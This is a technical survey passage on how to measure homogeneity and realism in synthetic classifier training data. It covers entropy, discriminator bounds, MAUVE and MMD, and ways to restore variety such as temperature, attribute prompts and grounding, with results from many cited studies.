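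A corpus can score well on variety because the developer asked for many different things. Suppose a generator writes one message for each of the 77 banking intents and repeats it 100 times. If the 77 messages are completely different, the Vendi score is 77, even though all the messages within each intent are identical.

Conditional entropy removes the variety that comes from the request. If X is the request and Y is the text, it is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known:

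H(Y | X) = H(X, Y) − H(X)

In the example, the intent determines the message, so the conditional entropy is zero. Its exponential, the effective number of messages per intent, is therefore 1. Computing the Vendi score separately for each label gives a similar figure. Neither calculation would show that the generator has linked a style too closely to a label, because both ignore differences between labels.

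Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, used conditional entropy to compare three model families with their training data. They chose OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo because the training data are public. Most prefixes appear too rarely in a corpus to show how many ways a text can continue, so they used a version of conditional entropy based on similarity matrices. They built one matrix for the prefixes and another for prefixes paired with continuations, then subtracted the entropy of the first from that of the second.

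With 20,000 prefixes of three to five tokens, the exponential of the conditional entropy was 338.6 for the real continuations in OLMo's training data. It was 218.9 when OLMo always chose the most probable next token, and 297.3 when it sampled from its unmodified probabilities, which is 12 percent below the real data. With the same sampling, the shortfall was about 8 percent for Pythia and GPT-Neo. Because the method treats similar prefixes as partly the same, these numbers are not literal counts of continuations per prefix.

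Models produced less varied text than their training data, even without a sampling setting that favours common words. The finding covers only continuations of two to four tokens, so it does not show how the gap changes over a whole message.

### Same meaning in different words

Wording and meaning can vary independently, so a single score can understate or overstate homogeneity. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, November 2026) compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts, using 25 measures of similarity and at least 30 answers per model to each prompt. They rescaled each measure so that 1 means answers by two different models are as alike as two answers by the same model, and 0 means they are as different as randomly paired answers from the whole collection.

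The models expressed similar content in different forms. Their answers scored 0.905 on embedding similarity, but 0.341 on BLEU and 0.115 on how the answers opened. A developer who combined texts from several generators and checked only the embeddings would see texts that look almost interchangeable and miss most of the variety in form.

Embedding similarity also predicted human judgments of form poorly. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and 0.14 with those for form, and the latter was not statistically significant. Checking whether both answers used lists predicted the form ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.59. Even for meaning, matching the answers sentence by sentence had a correlation of 0.61, higher than comparing whole answers.

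The same study measured both kinds of variety within single models, the usual source of a synthetic corpus. Two answers by one model to the same prompt had an average embedding similarity of 0.90 but a BLEU similarity of only 0.16. A collection of such answers would look varied by self-BLEU but repetitive by mean embedding similarity. Among 15 open models released between 2024 and 2026, the newer ones were also more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

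These results have no human comparison. Thirty people who answered the same question would also share a topic, so an embedding similarity of 0.90 may partly result from the question.

In the main experiment of *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, May 2026), three copies of a model exchanged messages for 1,000 rounds with no assigned topic. The researchers ran the experiment three times with each of five models. The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning, measured with embeddings, soon stopped moving away from where the conversation had started. The Vendi score divided by the number of texts fell by only 0.020 between the early and late rounds.

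The gap between models and people was far larger. The models' normalised Vendi score was 0.313 lower than that of Reddit discussions with the same topics and number of tokens. Part of the gap may be because a Reddit thread includes people with different views, while the conversations in the main experiment used copies of one model. Long conversations in which models respond to their own output also differ from separate requests for customer messages, so the size of the effect may not carry over to training data.

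The study also found that raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, about 36-fold but reduced its variety in meaning over a conversation from 0.15 to 0.02. In a separate test, a model trained to produce more varied output began repeating nonsense. Because the nonsense differed between conversations, the embedding distance between them went up. A developer should therefore read a sample of the texts before treating a higher score as an improvement.

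### Finding a baseline

No universal threshold separates a varied corpus from a homogeneous one. Real customer messages are repetitive too, and a bank may receive "where is my card" dozens of times a day. A synthetic corpus stripped of near-duplicates could score as more varied than the bank's real messages.

A low score is evidence of homogeneity only if a same-sized sample of human text for the same task scores higher. Suppose real messages fall into 100 equally common and completely different kinds. A random sample of 50 messages would contain about 40 of them on average, so its Vendi score could not be much above 40. A sample of 1,000 would score about 95. A developer who compared 50 human messages with 1,000 synthetic ones could conclude that the generator was more varied than people, even if the synthetic messages covered only 60 kinds.

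A bank with 300 human messages can draw 300 synthetic ones with the same mix of intents, calculate the variety score, and repeat the draw a hundred times. The spread of the results shows how much the synthetic score depends on the draw. Repeatedly drawing samples of fewer than 300 human messages, along with matching synthetic samples, gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in the human score.

Matching length takes more care. *SPA* excludes texts with fewer than 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. That suits articles but not customer messages. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people often wrote messages of three words or fewer and GPT-4o almost never did, so excluding short messages would discard many of the human texts that the model failed to imitate. It is safer to compare human and synthetic messages within bands of similar length, and to report separately how many messages fall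 into each band.

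## Comparing a synthetic corpus with human text

A synthetic corpus can match human text in its Vendi score and still contain the wrong texts. A thousand varied letters to a bank manager would score well on any measure of variety, but few customers write to a help desk in that style. The developer has to compare the corpus with human text for the same task to notice the mismatch.

One way to compare synthetic messages with human ones is to train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell them apart. If it succeeds on messages it has not seen before, the two kinds of text differ in some way. Veselovsky and colleagues used a discriminator to judge how believable their synthetic sarcasm was.

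### What a discriminator's accuracy proves

Imagine a perfect discriminator that knows how probable every possible message is in human text, p(x), and in synthetic text, q(x). Given equal numbers of both, its best strategy is to pick whichever source makes the message more probable. It then errs only when the message came from the other source. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, adds up these errors over all possible messages:

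smallest error = ½ Σ min(p(x), q(x))

The sum is the overlap between the two distributions. Total variation distance (TV) is 1 minus the overlap, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no message in common. The best possible accuracy is therefore

1 − ½(1 − TV) = (1 + TV)/2

No discriminator can be more accurate than the optimal one, so an accuracy of a implies that TV is at least 2a − 1, as *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves. If a discriminator is right 75 percent of the time, TV is at least 0.5, and the developer would have to replace at least half of the synthetic text to match the human distribution.

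Low accuracy proves much less, because the discriminator may be weak. According to *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024), this method underestimates TV by twice the difference between the trained discriminator's error rate and a perfect one's. If a perfect discriminator would be right 90 percent of the time and the trained one is right only 60 percent of the time, the developer will estimate a TV of 0.2 when the true value is 0.8.

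The bound also assumes that the test uses equal numbers of human and synthetic messages. With 300 human and 3,000 synthetic messages, a discriminator that always predicts "synthetic" is 91 percent accurate without having learned any difference between them. The two sets should also have the same mix of intents, or the discriminator can succeed by recognising topics. A small test set adds uncertainty. With 200 test messages, an accuracy of 75 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points, which lowers the bound on TV from 0.5 to about 0.38.

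### How easily discriminators succeed

Nieth and colleagues trained simple discriminators on texts of about 400 words written by people and by seven open models. They counted 67 linguistic features in each text, mostly grammatical ones such as past-tense verbs and participial clauses, and fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their accuracy figures.

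| Kind of text | Accuracy | AUC | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | 98.8% | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| BBC news | 95.4% | 0.992 | 0.91 |
| Introductions to research papers | 95.1% | 0.989 | 0.90 |
| Short stories | 92.3% | 0.970 | 0.85 |
| How-to articles | 92.0% | 0.981 | 0.84 |
| All five together | 88.1% | 0.949 | 0.76 |

The discriminator trained on all five kinds of text did worst, probably because the same feature can indicate model text in one kind and human text in another. For example, the models used more nouns than people did in conversation but fewer in academic writing. A developer should therefore train a discriminator on text from the task it will be used for.

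Shorter texts contain less evidence of whether a person or a model wrote them. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models imitate particular users' replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained BERT to separate the imitations from real replies. BERT was still at least 85 percent accurate whenever the models' prompt described the user.

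The researchers then added examples of the user's replies and related earlier posts, and in some cases fine-tuned the model. The best combination for each model typically lowered BERT's accuracy by about 10 points. Generating 20 replies and keeping the most human-looking one usually lowered it by another 5 to 10 points. They summarise overall accuracy as 70 to 80 percent, which means a total variation distance of at least 0.4 to 0.6.

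Part of this difference may come from the prompt, which asked for one-sentence replies. The human users had no such limit, and word count was among the more useful features for telling synthetic replies from human ones on Bluesky and Reddit.

The less detectable replies were also less similar in meaning to what the users had written. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20. The most human-looking of 20 candidate replies was also the closest in meaning only 5 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. The study did not involve labelled training data, but a developer who selects messages because they look human should check that they still fit their labels.

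Ready-made AI detectors are a poor substitute for a discriminator trained on the developer's own texts. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors misclassified an average of 61.3 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6 percent. The detectors relied partly on how predictable the wording was, and writing in a second language can also be predictable. Schnell argues more broadly that human writing has no single distribution, since it varies with the genre, the writer and the occasion.

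### When a detectable difference is harmless

Suppose every synthetic message ends with a full stop and no human message does. A discriminator could then tell the two corpora apart every time, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 1. But the full stop is equally common across intents, so it may not harm the classifier, just as courtesy did no harm in the kettle example when every message was courteous.

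A small difference between the corpora can also cause serious classifier errors. Suppose 5 percent of real messages are complaints that only hint at the problem, and the synthetic corpus lacks these but otherwise matches human text. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.05, and even the best possible discriminator would be right only 52.5 percent of the time, but a classifier trained on the synthetic corpus might miss every one of these complaints.

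When total variation distance (TV) is measured between distributions of labelled messages, a classifier's overall accuracy on human text can differ from its accuracy on synthetic text by at most the TV, which is 5 points in this example. A large TV allows a large loss of accuracy but does not imply one. The loss depends more on whether the features that separate human from synthetic text are also linked to particular labels, and whether the synthetic text covers the cases the classifier will be used on.

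In *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation from User Generated Text*, Chim, Ive and Liakata (2025) had a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 paraphrase human texts in varied styles. They trained classifiers on the paraphrases and tested them on human text. They also measured how much of the original style survived, using an encoder trained to recognise individual writing styles.

| | Yelp reviews | Transcribed conversations |
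|---|---|---|
| Task | Positive or negative | Divide speech into segments and label each as one of 42 acts |
| Style similarity to the original (maximum 1) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Result with human training data | F1 of 0.98 | 36% error |
| Result with paraphrases | F1 of 0.96 | 69% error |

The paraphrases lost about the same amount of style on both tasks, but performance dropped sharply only on the conversation task. A few words usually show whether a short review is positive, while a remark's role in a conversation can depend on its exact form. The loss of style may not explain the whole difference, because the paraphrased conversations also kept slightly less of their meaning than the reviews did. Much of the extra error came from finding segment boundaries, which a review classifier doesn't have to do.

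### Unrealistic texts and missing ones

A single distance also hides what kind of mismatch a corpus has. The table shows two hypothetical synthetic corpora for the same help desk.

| Kind of message | Human text | Corpus with gaps | Padded corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 50% | 62.5% | 40% |
| Ordinary complaints | 30% | 37.5% | 24% |
| Curt fragments | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Formal letters | 0% | 0% | 20% |
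| TV from human text | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Precision | – | 100% | 80% |
| Recall | – | 80% | 100% |

Two synthetic corpora of customer messages can be equally far from human text even though one lacks curt fragments and the other contains letters that no customer would send. Precision and recall distinguish these faults. Precision is the share of synthetic texts that resemble some human text, and recall is the share of human texts that resemble some synthetic text. A corpus that is missing the tail of the human distribution has low recall, even if every text in it is realistic.

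With real texts, the developer needs a rule for deciding when one text resembles another. A common rule represents each text as an embedding and draws a sphere around each human text, just large enough to reach its third-nearest human neighbour. Precision is the share of synthetic texts that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of human texts that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the synthetic texts. An unusual human message can have a very large sphere, so unrealistic texts near it count as realistic. The measures also ignore proportions, so a handful of curt fragments in the padded corpus could produce nearly the same recall as the correct 20 percent.

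MAUVE takes proportions into account. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, built it on earlier precision and recall measures for image generators. They start from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, weighted by one of them:

KL(Q | P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x))

If P is human text and Q is synthetic text, KL(Q | P) is large when the generator writes things people rarely write, and KL(P | Q) is large when people write things the generator rarely produces. Either one becomes infinite if the distribution in the denominator is missing a kind of text that the other contains. In the table, KL(P | Q) is infinite for the corpus with gaps, and KL(Q | P) is infinite for the padded one.

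MAUVE compares the human and synthetic distributions with mixtures of the two instead of with each other. A mixture contains every kind of text that either distribution contains, so the divergence of each distribution from the mixture is finite. Changing the mixture from almost all human to almost all synthetic traces out a curve, with one axis measuring unrealistic synthetic text and the other measuring human text that the synthetic distribution misses. The MAUVE score is the area under this curve. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different.

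The padded corpus and the corpus with gaps have the same MAUVE score, because the padded corpus relates to human text exactly as human text relates to the corpus with gaps, and swapping human and synthetic text reflects the curve without changing the area under it. A developer therefore has to look at the curve itself to tell which fault a corpus has.

Pillutla and colleagues compared text from Grover, an early generator of news articles, with human text. Top-p sampling, which excludes the least probable words, produced slightly more realistic text than sampling from the full distribution, but it left out more of what people write.

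To estimate the two distributions, the researchers embedded each text, clustered the embeddings and counted the human and synthetic texts in each cluster. They used 5,000 generated texts per setting. With only a few hundred texts, the counts vary a lot by chance. For example, 300 human messages spread evenly over 50 clusters average only six per cluster, and two separate samples of this size from the same source would show a total variation distance of about 0.23.

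### Comparing averages and spreads

Central moment discrepancy (CMD) does not need clusters. It compares the average embeddings of two corpora, then their variances, then higher moments, which describe features such as skew. If a and b are the ends of the range that each number in the embedding can take, and c_k is the average k-th power of the distance from the mean, the version with five moments is

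CMD = ‖mean(X) − mean(Y)‖ / |b − a| + Σ ‖c_k(X) − c_k(Y)‖ / |b − a|^k, for k from 2 to 5

CMD divides by powers of the range, which can make it insensitive to homogeneity. In the sentence-length example from the beginning, suppose the range is 0 to 100 words. Corpus A, which has the right spread but an average 7 words too high, scores 7/100 = 0.07. Corpus B has the right average but a variance of 16 instead of 100, so it scores 84/10,000 = 0.0084, plus about 0.0003 from the fourth moment. B's CMD is about an eighth of A's, even though B has lost nearly all its long sentences.

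*Knowledge-Infused Prompting* (2023) provided some of the early evidence of drift in synthetic medical text. It used CMD to compare real data with text written by ChatGPT for six clinical datasets and found raised CMD scores, even when the prompt contained real examples. On two text-classification datasets, models trained on the full human data averaged an F1 of 77.0. Models trained on five real examples per class and 5,000 synthetic texts averaged 59.0 when the ChatGPT prompt had no examples and 64.1 when it did. The generator was GPT-3.5, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

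Nieth and colleagues used another measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), on their 67 linguistic features. A function called a kernel gives each pair of texts a similarity score, and the calculation compares the averages:

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among synthetic texts − 2 × average similarity between the two kinds

With the kernel they used, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it responds to differences in both average and spread. To calculate how large MMD would be by chance, they repeatedly drew two separate samples of 600 human texts and compared them. The 95 percent interval for MMD² between these samples had an upper limit of about 0.0025, and every model's MMD² from human text exceeded that limit on every kind of text. Including one to three human examples in the prompt usually made little difference.

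In a separate check of variance, the features of the models' text generally varied less than those of human text in four of the five kinds of text, but more in conversation. MMD would have been high in both cases, so it makes sense to report variance alongside it.

The MMD between two human samples fell sharply as their size grew from 50 to 400 texts, then more slowly. A developer with only 100 human messages could therefore detect a large difference but could easily miss a moderate one.

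### How quickly a classifier learns the data

While all these measures compare the texts themselves, Lago and colleagues compared how a classifier learns from them, using three quantities from earlier work on human data. At several points during training, they recorded the probability the classifier gave to each example's correct label. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities, its variability is their standard deviation, and its correctness is the share of points at which the classifier chose the correct label.

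The table shows three imaginary messages in a two-label task, each checked five times.

| Probability of the correct label | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.0 | Easy |
| 0.10, 0.08, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0 | Hard |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.35, 0.80, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.4 | Ambiguous |

Easy examples have high confidence and low variability. Hard examples have low confidence and low variability, often because the label is wrong or the text is very unusual. Ambiguous examples have high variability and tend to lie near the boundary between labels.

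Lago and colleagues used six open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to generate data for five-grade sentiment, emotions in tweets, part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing. They tried four prompts:

- instructions and the average text length only
- the same with two human examples
- the same with two easy, two ambiguous and two hard human examples
- the last of these with an explicit request for ambiguous texts

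They attribute the need to generate 3 to 25 times as much text both to their strict near-duplicate filter, which used a Jaccard threshold of 0.4, and to the cautious sampling settings that tagging and parsing required, which made the output less varied. The extra text therefore does not reflect repetition in the sentiment data alone.

Most of the synthetic sentiment and emotion data was easier to learn than the human data, as measured by correctness. Gemma 27B produced hard examples for sentiment but none for emotions. For dependency parsing, the synthetic data was much harder to learn than the human data, probably because so many of the generated annotations were faulty.

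The choice of prompt had no consistent effect. Adding two human examples to the sentiment prompt made Llama's texts noticeably easier to learn but barely changed Gemma 12B's. Asking for ambiguous texts slightly raised variability for five of the six models on sentiment and had mixed effects on emotions.

No prompt closed the accuracy gap either. The sentiment accuracies given earlier cover only four generators and the prompt that included easy, ambiguous and hard examples. Across all six generators and four prompts, sentiment accuracy ranged from 19.2 to 44.1 percent with synthetic data, compared with 58.1 percent with human data. On emotions, where the score measures the overlap between predicted and correct labels, scores ranged from 26.4 to 43.5 with synthetic data, compared with 59.0 with human data.

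Matching the difficulty of human data did not ensure accurate classification either. The sentiment data generated by Llama was among the closest to the human data on confidence, variability and correctness, but a classifier trained on it reached only 40.7 percent accuracy.

The researchers also trained sentiment classifiers on selected thirds of each dataset:

| Training data | Human | Synthetic (four generators) |
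|---|---|---|
| Everything | 58.1% | 38.3–43.0% |
| Random third | 54.2% | 17.6–38.7% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 56.5% | 17.6–38.6% |
| Third with the highest correctness | 59.3% | 35.5–42.4% |

The easiest human examples were nearly as useful for training as the full human dataset, while the easiest synthetic ones were often much less useful than the full synthetic sets. This fits the idea that easy synthetic texts repeat the same obvious cues. But some of the lowest scores probably come from failed training runs. Classifiers trained on several unrelated subsets scored exactly 17.6 percent on this test and 20.0 percent on the Yelp reviews, which is what a classifier would score if it gave every review the same grade. Selecting for high correctness avoided these failures, but it beat the full synthetic set for only one of the four generators.

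### Training on synthetic text and testing on human text

The most direct test is to train the classifier on the synthetic corpus and measure its accuracy on human text. This measures only the differences that affect the task, so a harmless difference in the use of full stops does not lower the score. The test does not explain a low score, so the other measures are still useful.

The score needs a baseline, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on whatever human text is available or of the generator's direct answers. With 200 human test messages and an accuracy of about 80 percent, the margin of error is about 5.5 points. Treating two such scores as if they came from different messages would give a margin of almost 8 points on their difference.

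Testing both classifiers on the same messages narrows the margin of error considerably. Suppose they are both right or both wrong on 176 of the 200 messages, which therefore do not help to separate them. Of the other 24, the classifier trained on human text gets 17 right and the other classifier gets 7. The difference is 10 messages, or 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of just under 5 points.

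A few hundred messages are too few to measure performance on many rare classes. With 77 banking intents, 200 messages average fewer than three per intent, so a developer might group similar intents before calculating macro-F1.

### An order of tests for 300 human messages

None of these studies tested which order of diagnostics works best. The order below starts with quick checks and easily repaired faults, and ends with the measures that need more text.

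1. Before writing any prompts, set aside 200 of the 300 messages for a final test. Use 20 of the others as examples in the prompts and keep 80 for diagnosis. A message that has appeared in a prompt should not be in either test, because the generator may have copied it.
2. Check the synthetic corpus for near-duplicates and wrong labels. Training a classifier on it and reading the examples with the lowest confidence is a quick way to find mislabelled ones. Correct the class proportions too, if the real ones are known.
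3. Test the classifier on the 80 diagnostic messages. The margin of error is about 9 points, so only a large failure will stand out in the score, but the individual mistakes may show a pattern, such as missed complaints that are very short.
4. Compare message length, opening words and politeness markers in the 80 human messages and in synthetic samples with the same mix of intents. Then check whether any feature that differs is also linked to a label in the synthetic data. Such a feature is more urgent than one that differs equally across all labels.
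5. Train a discriminator with a few simple features, using cross-validation, which repeatedly trains it on part of the data and tests it on the rest. As a check, run the same procedure on two random halves of the human messages, where the accuracy should be close to 50 percent. The features with the largest weights may reveal differences that the counts missed.
6. Change the prompts or the mix of data, and repeat steps 2 to 5 as needed. Then run the final test once on the 200 reserved messages. Repeatedly choosing the version that scores best on them would make the result too optimistic.
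7. After the final test, use all 300 messages to calculate MMD, precision and recall, with comparisons between human samples to show how much the results vary by chance. MAUVE can wait until there are several thousand human messages.

If the classifier does well on the final test, high discriminator accuracy is no reason to regenerate the corpus. Repeating the test on new messages after the classifier goes into use is still worthwhile, since 200 messages may include few or none of the rarest kinds.

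## Ways to restore variety, and how well they work

A developer whose synthetic corpus is too uniform can change how the generator picks words, rewrite the prompts, or change which texts go into the training set. These remedies address different causes. Raising the temperature should help if the generator could produce rare wordings but seldom does, while a more detailed prompt should help if the original request was too vague. A higher diversity score isn't enough to confirm either cause, because nonsense also scores well. A better test is whether a classifier trained on the new corpus becomes more accurate on human text.

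### Changing how the generator picks words

A temperature above 1 makes rare words more likely. If two wordings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1.3 raises the rarer one's probability to about 0.16. Logit suppression lowers the logits of tokens that already appear often in the corpus, which makes other tokens more likely. A logit is the score that a model gives each possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. Lowering it by 1 divides the token's odds by about 2.7.

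Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, tested both methods with GPT-3 on eight classification tasks, including film reviews and emotions in tweets. They generated text at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3, with and without a penalty on the 100 most frequent tokens. The largest penalty, 7.5, divides a token's odds by about 1,800. They then trained BERT on the generated text and tested it on human text.

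Both methods made the texts more varied, but also made them match their labels less often. Suppression caused more mismatches, perhaps because it can block words that are needed to fit the label. After hundreds of messages about missing cards, for example, it would make the generator less likely to use the word "card". Each method still produced a better classifier than a temperature of 0.3 alone. Using both together was hardly better than using only a high temperature.

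The researchers then corrected the labels in an oracle study, which uses correct answers a developer would not normally have. The corrected labels came from a classifier trained on human data for seven tasks, and from GPT-3 for film reviews. When the texts were generated with both a high temperature and suppression, correcting every label raised accuracy by 14.4 percentage points. Using both methods rather than neither had added 9.4 points before correction, and it added 17.8 points afterwards. This implies that correction added only about 6 points for texts generated with neither method, so wrong labels had been offsetting much of the benefit of variety.

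The 14.4 points probably overstate what label correction alone can do, because a labeller trained on human data also passes on information about where human annotators draw boundaries. But correcting every label may not be necessary. When the same labeller checked only 180 texts and simple classifiers trained on its answers relabelled the rest, BERT outperformed GPT-3's direct answers on average.

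These results come from a model older than ChatGPT, and later findings on temperature are mixed. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) compares classifiers trained on texts generated at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. The texts generated at 1.2 gave the best accuracy, but only after longer training, so a developer who trains every classifier for the same time could wrongly reject the more varied data. *BARE* (2025) reports that changing the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B brought small gains compared with those from its own method, which uses base models as generators. Although *BARE* tested question answering and coding rather than classification, its result fits the evidence that fine-tuning and preference training remove variety in meaning, which varying the wording may not restore.

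Some developers cannot change temperature or top-p. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026), for example, used a version of GPT-5 mini that offered no control over either setting.

Wu and Farnia propose correcting the corpus after generation. The developer generates several texts per prompt and weights each one, keeping the total weight per prompt fixed. An algorithm then shifts weight towards the less typical texts until the corpus reaches a target conditional entropy, while staying as close as possible to the original output. They prove that if the target equals the entropy of the real data, the exact version of this correction cannot move the distribution further from the real one. However, reweighting cannot add kinds of message that the generator never wrote.

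### Asking for particular kinds of text

Attribute prompts specify the characteristics of each text. For *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023), Yu, Zhuang and colleagues asked ChatGPT which attributes matter for a task and what values they could take, then selected the best suggestions by hand. For news articles, they chose subtopic, location, writing style and length. Each prompt combined random values of these attributes, and could be used to request, for example, a short opinion piece about defence spending set in Europe. There were 400 to 1,000 combinations per class.

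The researchers compared these prompts with simple ones that named only the class. They trained BERT on equal amounts of each kind of data and tested it on human-written text. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| Dataset | Classes | Simple prompts | Attribute prompts | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 26 | 76.2 | 82.3 | 81.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 23 | 57.0 | 65.7 | 81.1 |
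| Reddit posts | 45 | 53.8 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Stack Exchange questions | 50 | 41.3 | 47.4 | 63.3 |

Attribute prompts added 6 to 9 points on every dataset, though only the news data matched human data. Raising the temperature of the simple prompts did not help significantly.

Variety itself seems to have caused part of the gain. When Yu and colleagues fixed one attribute at a single value and let the others vary, F1 usually fell. Combining the best-performing value of every attribute into one prompt worked much worse than combining values at random.

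The extra variety did not always make the corpus more like human text. With simple prompts, about 68 percent of the generated news was set in North America and 0.7 percent in Africa. The real articles were also heavily concentrated in North America, so spreading the locations evenly made the corpus less like them in that respect. But an article's location mostly has little to do with its topic, and covering more places probably stopped the classifier from relying on location.

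Attributes can also make labels wrong. A subtopic such as the effect of tariffs on manufacturers could belong to "economy" or "international business". Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT find and remove such overlaps, and F1 was 1 to 4 points lower without this step.

This early result does not hold for every newer generator. *Attributes as Textual Genes* (Han, Liu and Huang, 2025) repeated the comparison with four generators, adding two real examples to both kinds of prompt. The table shows F1 for the two text-classification tasks.

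| Generator | News, simple | News, attributes | Stack Exchange, simple | Stack Exchange, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 40.2 | 47.9 |
| Phi-4 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 48.1 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3 | 82.9 | 51.8 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.8 | 81.3 | 52.2 | 49.2 |

Attributes raised the scores for GPT-3.5 by about 8 points on both tasks but slightly lowered those for GPT-4o. The real examples cannot fully explain this difference, because GPT-3.5 had them too. Newer generators may already produce more useful texts from a simple prompt. On four other tasks that involved classifying the relation between two named things, attributes still raised the scores for GPT-4o by 2 to 3 points and for Llama by 6 to 13.

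Two studies from 2026 tested different changes to prompts and got different results. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues varied the requested writing style within a dataset and found that style attributes improved intent classifiers. Lago and colleagues changed the number and difficulty of the examples in the prompt, but used the same examples for every text in a dataset, and found no consistent effect on how easily a classifier learned the data. These results are compatible if a generator needs different instructions for different texts, which would also explain why fixed attributes did badly in Yu and colleagues' test.

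### Reducing repetition between prompts

A generator normally starts each request with no record of the texts it has already produced. Lingo and Chhajer asked GPT-5 mini for five exam questions at a time, 200 times. In the last 50 batches, 34 percent of the questions were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. For ideas about sustainable packaging, the figure was about 4 percent.

Their remedy stores an embedding of every accepted text and rejects new ones that are too similar. It also discards ideas the model itself rates as obvious, and rewrites the prompt for each batch to list recent ideas and neglected categories. This reduced the near-duplicate rate from 5.6 percent to zero in their main comparison. The drop to zero is less impressive because the filter and the measurement used the same similarity threshold, although a second encoder supported the result. These figures don't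 measure how useful the texts are for training a classifier.

A simpler method is to ask for many texts in one prompt, so that the model can see the earlier ones as it writes the later ones. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (El-Hajjami and Salinesi, 2025) compared one text per prompt with 20. GPT-4.1 nano wrote 500 software requirements per label for four classification tasks, such as whether a requirement concerns security. The researchers also tried an optimised prompt, which the same model repeatedly revised to make the texts as different in meaning as possible, using its own feedback on sample texts. The table shows the weighted F1 of BERT on human text.

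| Task | One per prompt | 20 per prompt | 20, optimised prompt | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.325 | 0.763 | 0.718 | 0.685 |
| Quality | 0.430 | 0.590 | 0.609 | 0.688 |
| Functional | 0.365 | 0.425 | 0.750 | 0.845 |
| Defects | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.448 | 0.372 |

Asking for 20 texts per prompt instead of one improved all four classifiers, by 6 to 43.8 points. The largest gain, on security, partly reflects a low starting point. The classifier trained on data from single-text prompts scored 0.325, well below the score of about 0.49 it would have gotten by always answering "not security". Synthetic data beat human data on security and defects, but the human set for defects had only 131 examples in six unequal classes, and the researchers trained on 70 percent of them.

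Optimising the prompt for diversity helped on two tasks but lowered F1 on the other two, security and defects. The optimisation targeted average similarity in meaning but barely changed it. It did reduce repeated phrases on all four tasks, so a developer who chose prompts by phrase diversity alone would have picked the worse training set for security and defects.

### Starting from real texts

Veselovsky and colleagues compared three remedies on sarcasm detection. They first read hundreds of tweets that ChatGPT had written from simple prompts, with a temperature of 1 and penalties for repeated words. The tweets still covered few topics, relied on obvious forms of sarcasm, such as opening with "Oh" or "Wow", and were easy to tell from real ones.

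The first remedy was grounding, which put a real tweet in each prompt. ChatGPT either wrote similar tweets or rewrote the original, producing both sarcastic and sincere versions. The real tweets did not need labels. The second remedy added a taxonomy. ChatGPT listed the ways a text can be sarcastic and was then asked to write each kind in turn. The third remedy trained a discriminator on real and synthetic tweets and used it to remove synthetic tweets from the grounded set that looked machine-written.

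The researchers trained a small language model on each set and tested it on human-written tweets. The last column shows the share of each set that a discriminator classified as human-written.

| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Grounded, similar tweets | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Grounded, rewritten tweets | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
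| Grounded with taxonomy | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Grounded, then filtered | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Human tweets | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because always answering "not sarcastic" would be right 77 percent of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.43. Grounding closed more than half the macro-F1 gap between data from simple prompts and human data. The small classifier still did slightly worse than ChatGPT, which generated its training data and scored 0.59 when answering directly.

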